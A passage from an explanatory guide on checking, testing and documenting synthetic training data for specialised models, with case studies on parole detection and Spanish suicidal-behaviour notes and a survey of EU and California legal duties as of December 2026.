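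For most large sets, the sensible plan is to combine the last two. The expert reads the 696 flagged items and 300 random unflagged ones in mixed order, without knowing which are which, which takes about 100 hours in total. If the unflagged sample contains no errors, at most about 1.4% of the unflagged items are faulty, by the same calculation as before. It doesn't yet look promising to save more time by predicting which items will divide the reviewers and giving only those a second reading. The best model that Borgohain and Mariathas tried had an AUC of only 0.58, barely better than guessing.

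When the review finds an error, the builder should also check other items from the same source or prompt. After repairs, the builder must measure the error rate on a fresh random sample, because the items the expert has already read and corrected contain fewer errors than the rest of the set.

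## Testing the trained model and documenting the data

Even a data set without errors can make a model worse, because learning new facts can disturb facts the model already learned. The builder therefore has to test the trained model on real cases as well as check the data.

### The comparison to run

To find out whether synthetic data helped, a builder compares three versions of one model: untuned, fine-tuned on real data only, and fine-tuned on the same real data plus the synthetic data. If the third version performs no better than the second, the builder has no reason to keep the synthetic data. The comparison includes the untuned version because a current model with a good prompt may already perform well enough.

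Both fine-tuned versions should train for the same number of steps. Otherwise the version with more data also gets more training, and the extra training alone could explain a better score.

The test cases must not influence how the training data is generated, so the builder can't show them to the generator as examples, write prompts after reading them, or use them to choose a filter. All notes about one patient should be kept together in either the training data or the test data, as should all filings in one lawsuit and all articles about one event. If a test case is a public judgment or news article, the generator may have memorised it and may repeat it in a synthetic example. Using test cases published after the generator was trained avoids this.

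Small differences in score may be luck. Suppose two versions of the model give different verdicts on 30 of 300 real notes, and the one trained with synthetic data is right on 21 of those 30. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, as often as 30 coin tosses give at least 21 heads or at least 21 tails. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur about 36% of the time, so an 18 to 12 result would be weak evidence of improvement.

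### Why synthetic test cases hide errors

Setting aside part of the synthetic data for testing is cheaper, but the score then measures how often the model agrees with the generator. If the generator learned Florida's old four-year deadline, that deadline will appear in both the training and test answers. A model will then be marked correct for repeating it and wrong for giving the current one.

*Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection* (Mitra, Druhl and colleagues, 2026) shows how far results on synthetic and real test data can diverge. The team wanted to use clinical notes to identify patients on parole or probation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 10,014 short labelled examples. The team removed near-duplicates, had GPT-4.1 label the rest independently, and kept the 7,579 on which the two models largely agreed. They trained only on synthetic examples, then tested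 on held-out synthetic examples and on 293 real notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs that two experts had labelled.

The table gives the average F1 score across three categories: parole, probation, and unclear or neither.

| System | Synthetic test | Real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search that allows for negation | 61% | 78% |
| Clinical RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 81% |
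| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples | 78% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 30 synthetic examples in the prompt | 92% | 87% |

Clinical RoBERTa, a small model pre-trained on medical text, tied for the top score among the five systems on the synthetic test, while keyword search scored poorly. On real notes, Clinical RoBERTa was the worst of the five, and keyword search scored more than twice as high. A builder with only the synthetic test could easily have chosen Clinical RoBERTa.

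The synthetic examples averaged 15 words, and the real notes averaged 729. The team cut each real note into overlapping passages, about 18 per note, and combined the results. Most passages presumably didn't concern the patient's legal status, and the synthetic examples had contained little irrelevant text from which the models could learn to ignore such passages. If one flagged passage were enough to label a whole note, a false-alarm rate of 5% per passage would mislabel about 60% of 18-passage notes. Mitra and colleagues suggest more generally that models like RoBERTa may depend too much on patterns peculiar to synthetic text.

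The clearest evidence that the synthetic data helped is the seven-point gain for Llama 3.3 70B, because little changed in that comparison except the examples and the request to reason step by step, and that request alone made almost no difference. But the examples were in the prompt, so the gain didn't come from training. The evidence for fine-tuning is incomplete because the team didn't report a score for Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning. The team also trained no model on real notes, so the study can't show whether a few hundred real examples would have done better than 5,305 synthetic ones.

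The test on real notes was also easier than ordinary use because none of them recorded that a patient was *not* on parole or probation, as a quarter of the synthetic examples did. And 60% of the test notes concerned parole or probation, partly because the team had searched for those words. In a hospital's full records that share would be far lower, so a larger share of the notes the model flagged would be false positives. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from 293 notes from one health system how the method would work elsewhere.

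### When the rare category is entirely synthetic

A Mexican study, *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* (Villagomez-Garcia, Martínez-Miranda and Rodríguez-González, 2026), did compare training with and without synthetic text. It used 374 records of screening interviews, which averaged about 34 words each. Only 11 came from people without suicidal behaviour. The team added paraphrases of the real records and about 7,000 synthetic records written by GPT-4o, and kept both out of the test data.

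In preliminary tests, three simple classifiers had these average F1 scores for telling whether a record showed suicidal behaviour:

| Classifier | Real only | Real plus synthetic | Synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Classifiers trained only on synthetic text always did worse than those trained on real text. Adding synthetic text to the real text helped one classifier a great deal and hardly changed the others. On the harder task of separating suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts, adding both the paraphrases and the synthetic text raised four models' scores by 0.03 to 0.07. The best model, a Spanish language model called BETO, stayed at 0.36.

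In the final test of the first task, the team reserved all 11 real negative records for testing, so the support vector machine's only training examples of that category were synthetic. Its F1 fell to 0.53. Its overall accuracy was 86%, but it correctly identified only 9% of people without suicidal behaviour, or about one of the 11. The published figures imply that each round of testing used all 11 with about 73 other records, so a program that labelled every record "suicidal behaviour" would have been right about 87% of the time.

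The synthetic negatives may not be the main cause. Five mental health specialists who read 20 of the real texts, with no other information, scored an F1 of only 0.29. Many of the answers are as short as "to feel better", and training data cannot supply information missing from the interview. With only 11 negatives, one changed verdict also moves the recognition rate by nine percentage points, and Villagomez-Garcia and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their comparison has the right design, but it is too small to show whether the synthetic text helped.

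### Tests that an average can't replace

The Mexican result would have been easy to miss without a separate score for the rare category. A builder should set a minimum number of real test cases for each category that matters, since even if a model passes all 30 cases in a category, its true failure rate could still be about 10%. If there aren't enough real cases, an expert can write some. Cases from the generator would bring back the problem of shared errors.

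Testers should compare the tuned and untuned models' scores for each group of patients or clients to see whether training widened the gaps between groups. For example, accuracy can rise from 80% to 85% overall while staying at 80% for women and reaching 90% for men. In law the groups should include jurisdictions, and in news they should include languages and regions.

To test whether a model will say "I don't know", the builder mixes answerable questions with ones that the supplied source can't answer. Some of the unanswerable questions should rest on false assumptions. The builder measures how often the model declines to answer each kind of question. Both rates are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the unanswerable questions.

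The last set of questions is unrelated to the training data. It should test general knowledge, which fine-tuning can erode, and include open questions like the one about making money quickly, which drew malicious answers in earlier experiments. The builder should ask each question several times at the settings users will have, rather than once at temperature 0. Standard medical benchmarks missed the misinformation planted in The Pile, so the builder also needs to ask directly about any claim that appears in many training examples. A builder with access to the model's internal activity can also check it for the early warning signals.

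### A record for every item

When a test exposes a wrong answer, someone has to find the examples that taught it. Mitra and colleagues name the models that generated, verified and labelled their examples, but only for the data set as a whole. Tracing one fault requires a record for each item, as in this invented example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | FL-0412, a paraphrase of FL-0398 |
| Generator | Model name, exact version and settings |
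| Prompt | Client-question template, version 3 |
| Source | Florida Statutes, section 95.11, downloaded 14 May 2026 |
| Valid for | Florida crashes after 24 March 2023 |
| Checks passed | Source comparison and date check, with the version of each checker |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 7, a Florida injury lawyer |
| Dates | Generated 15 May 2026, reviewed 20 May 2026 |
| Used in | Training run 12 |

If a journal retracts a study, the builder searches the source field and withdraws every item that relied on it, then uses the item numbers to find and withdraw paraphrases and translations of those items. The rest of the set can stay.

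A change in the law needs different treatment. An answer about a 2022 crash is still true after the legislature shortens the deadline, if the question gives the date. The "valid for" field lets the builder find the affected items, add missing dates, and generate new examples under the new rule.

The other fields work the same way. If reviewers find that one version of a generator gave nearly every patient a penicillin allergy, the builder can remove that version's output. If a reviewer turns out to have approved outdated treatments, the builder can send those items to another reviewer.

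The builder should regularly check the list of sources against retraction notices and, for court rulings, a citator, to find items that should be withdrawn. Withdrawing an item doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so the builder should use the record of training runs to identify which models to retest and perhaps retrain. The builder should keep withdrawn items in a separate archive so that people can still reconstruct what an older model trained on.

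### Legal duties in December 2026

The law requires much less detail than this, and much of the law isn't in force yet. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data-quality rules for systems the Act classes as high-risk. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. The summary at the top of the page, which has no legal force, omits "to the best extent possible". Developers must also have suitable practices covering the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, the assumptions behind it, and its biases and gaps. The article doesn't mention synthetic data, so generated examples have to meet the same standard as real ones.

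These rules were due to start in August 2026 for many systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

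*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that Annex III includes employment, education and credit assessment. Annex III also covers emergency patient triage and tools that help judges research and apply the law. It would not normally cover a private lawyer's research tool or a newspaper's summariser.

Under the 2026 amendment, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, a developer may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, can't do this effectively. A developer who needs real patient records should therefore document why synthetic ones aren't enough, for example because they contain the generator's stereotypes.

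Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, already have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. They must use a standard form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it began. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

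On the form, providers report whether they trained the model on synthetic data and which models generated it, but not how much there was or how many errors it contained. The form also leaves out the use of AI to clean or enrich data, which might cover labels that a model adds to real notes. Providers must name a public data set only if it makes up more than 3% of their public data of that type. The synthetic parole set, at roughly 115,000 words, would not reach that share in a large model's training text.

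Most builders of specialised models don't have to complete the form. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models explains that someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) applies to more of these builders. It covers anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, and fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training data on their websites. It must give the sources, the types and approximate number of data points, the collection dates, any cleaning, and whether they used synthetic data generation. Explaining why they used it is optional.

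The act defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data that has some of the same statistical characteristics. Grounded generation fits that description fairly well, but a developer might argue that closed-book generation doesn't. The act exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, and it doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public. A note-writing tool that only those staff use therefore appears to fall outside the act. A classifier that generates no text also appears to fall outside it.

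In October 2021 the American, Canadian and British medical-device regulators published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Two of them are that test data should be independent of the training data and that data should represent the intended patients. The principles don't deal specifically with synthetic data, but a developer who took both training and test cases from one generator would struggle to call the two sets independent. The principles don't apply to software that isn't a medical device, including legal and news tools and some hospital software.

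### Use, repair or reject

The builder has to decide from the tests whether a model is fit to use, because meeting these duties doesn't establish that. The builder should write down the conditions for passing before seeing the results, when it is less tempting to excuse a poor score.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Use | The model beats both the untuned version and the one trained on real data alone, by more than chance would explain. It meets the limits set for dangerous errors, rare cases and each group, declines when it should, and behaves no worse outside its field. Every item has a record. |
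| Repair | The model is useful overall, but its failures trace to particular sources, prompts or topics that the builder can correct. |
| Reject | The synthetic data brings no benefit, dangerous errors remain with no known cause, or there are too few real cases to test the intended use. |

Where no real training data exists, the builder has to compare the trained model with the untuned model and a simple rule, such as keyword search. After correcting the training data, the builder needs to test the model on real cases that nobody has used before. If the builder keeps correcting the data until the model passes the same 300 notes, the model may have improved only on those notes, so it makes sense to reserve a second set at the start.

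Under these conditions, the fine-tuned Clinical RoBERTa model should clearly be rejected, because keyword search finds parole and probation far better. Llama 3.3 70B with synthetic examples is worth repairing, but it needs testing on notes that rule out parole or probation and on a sample of ordinary records. It would also need a limit on who sees its output, because Mitra and colleagues warn that a wrong label could affect a patient's access to services. The Mexican classifier isn't ready for screening, and its developers present it as a feasibility study. Their next step is to collect more real records from people without suicidal behaviour, because another 7,000 synthetic records couldn't replace them.
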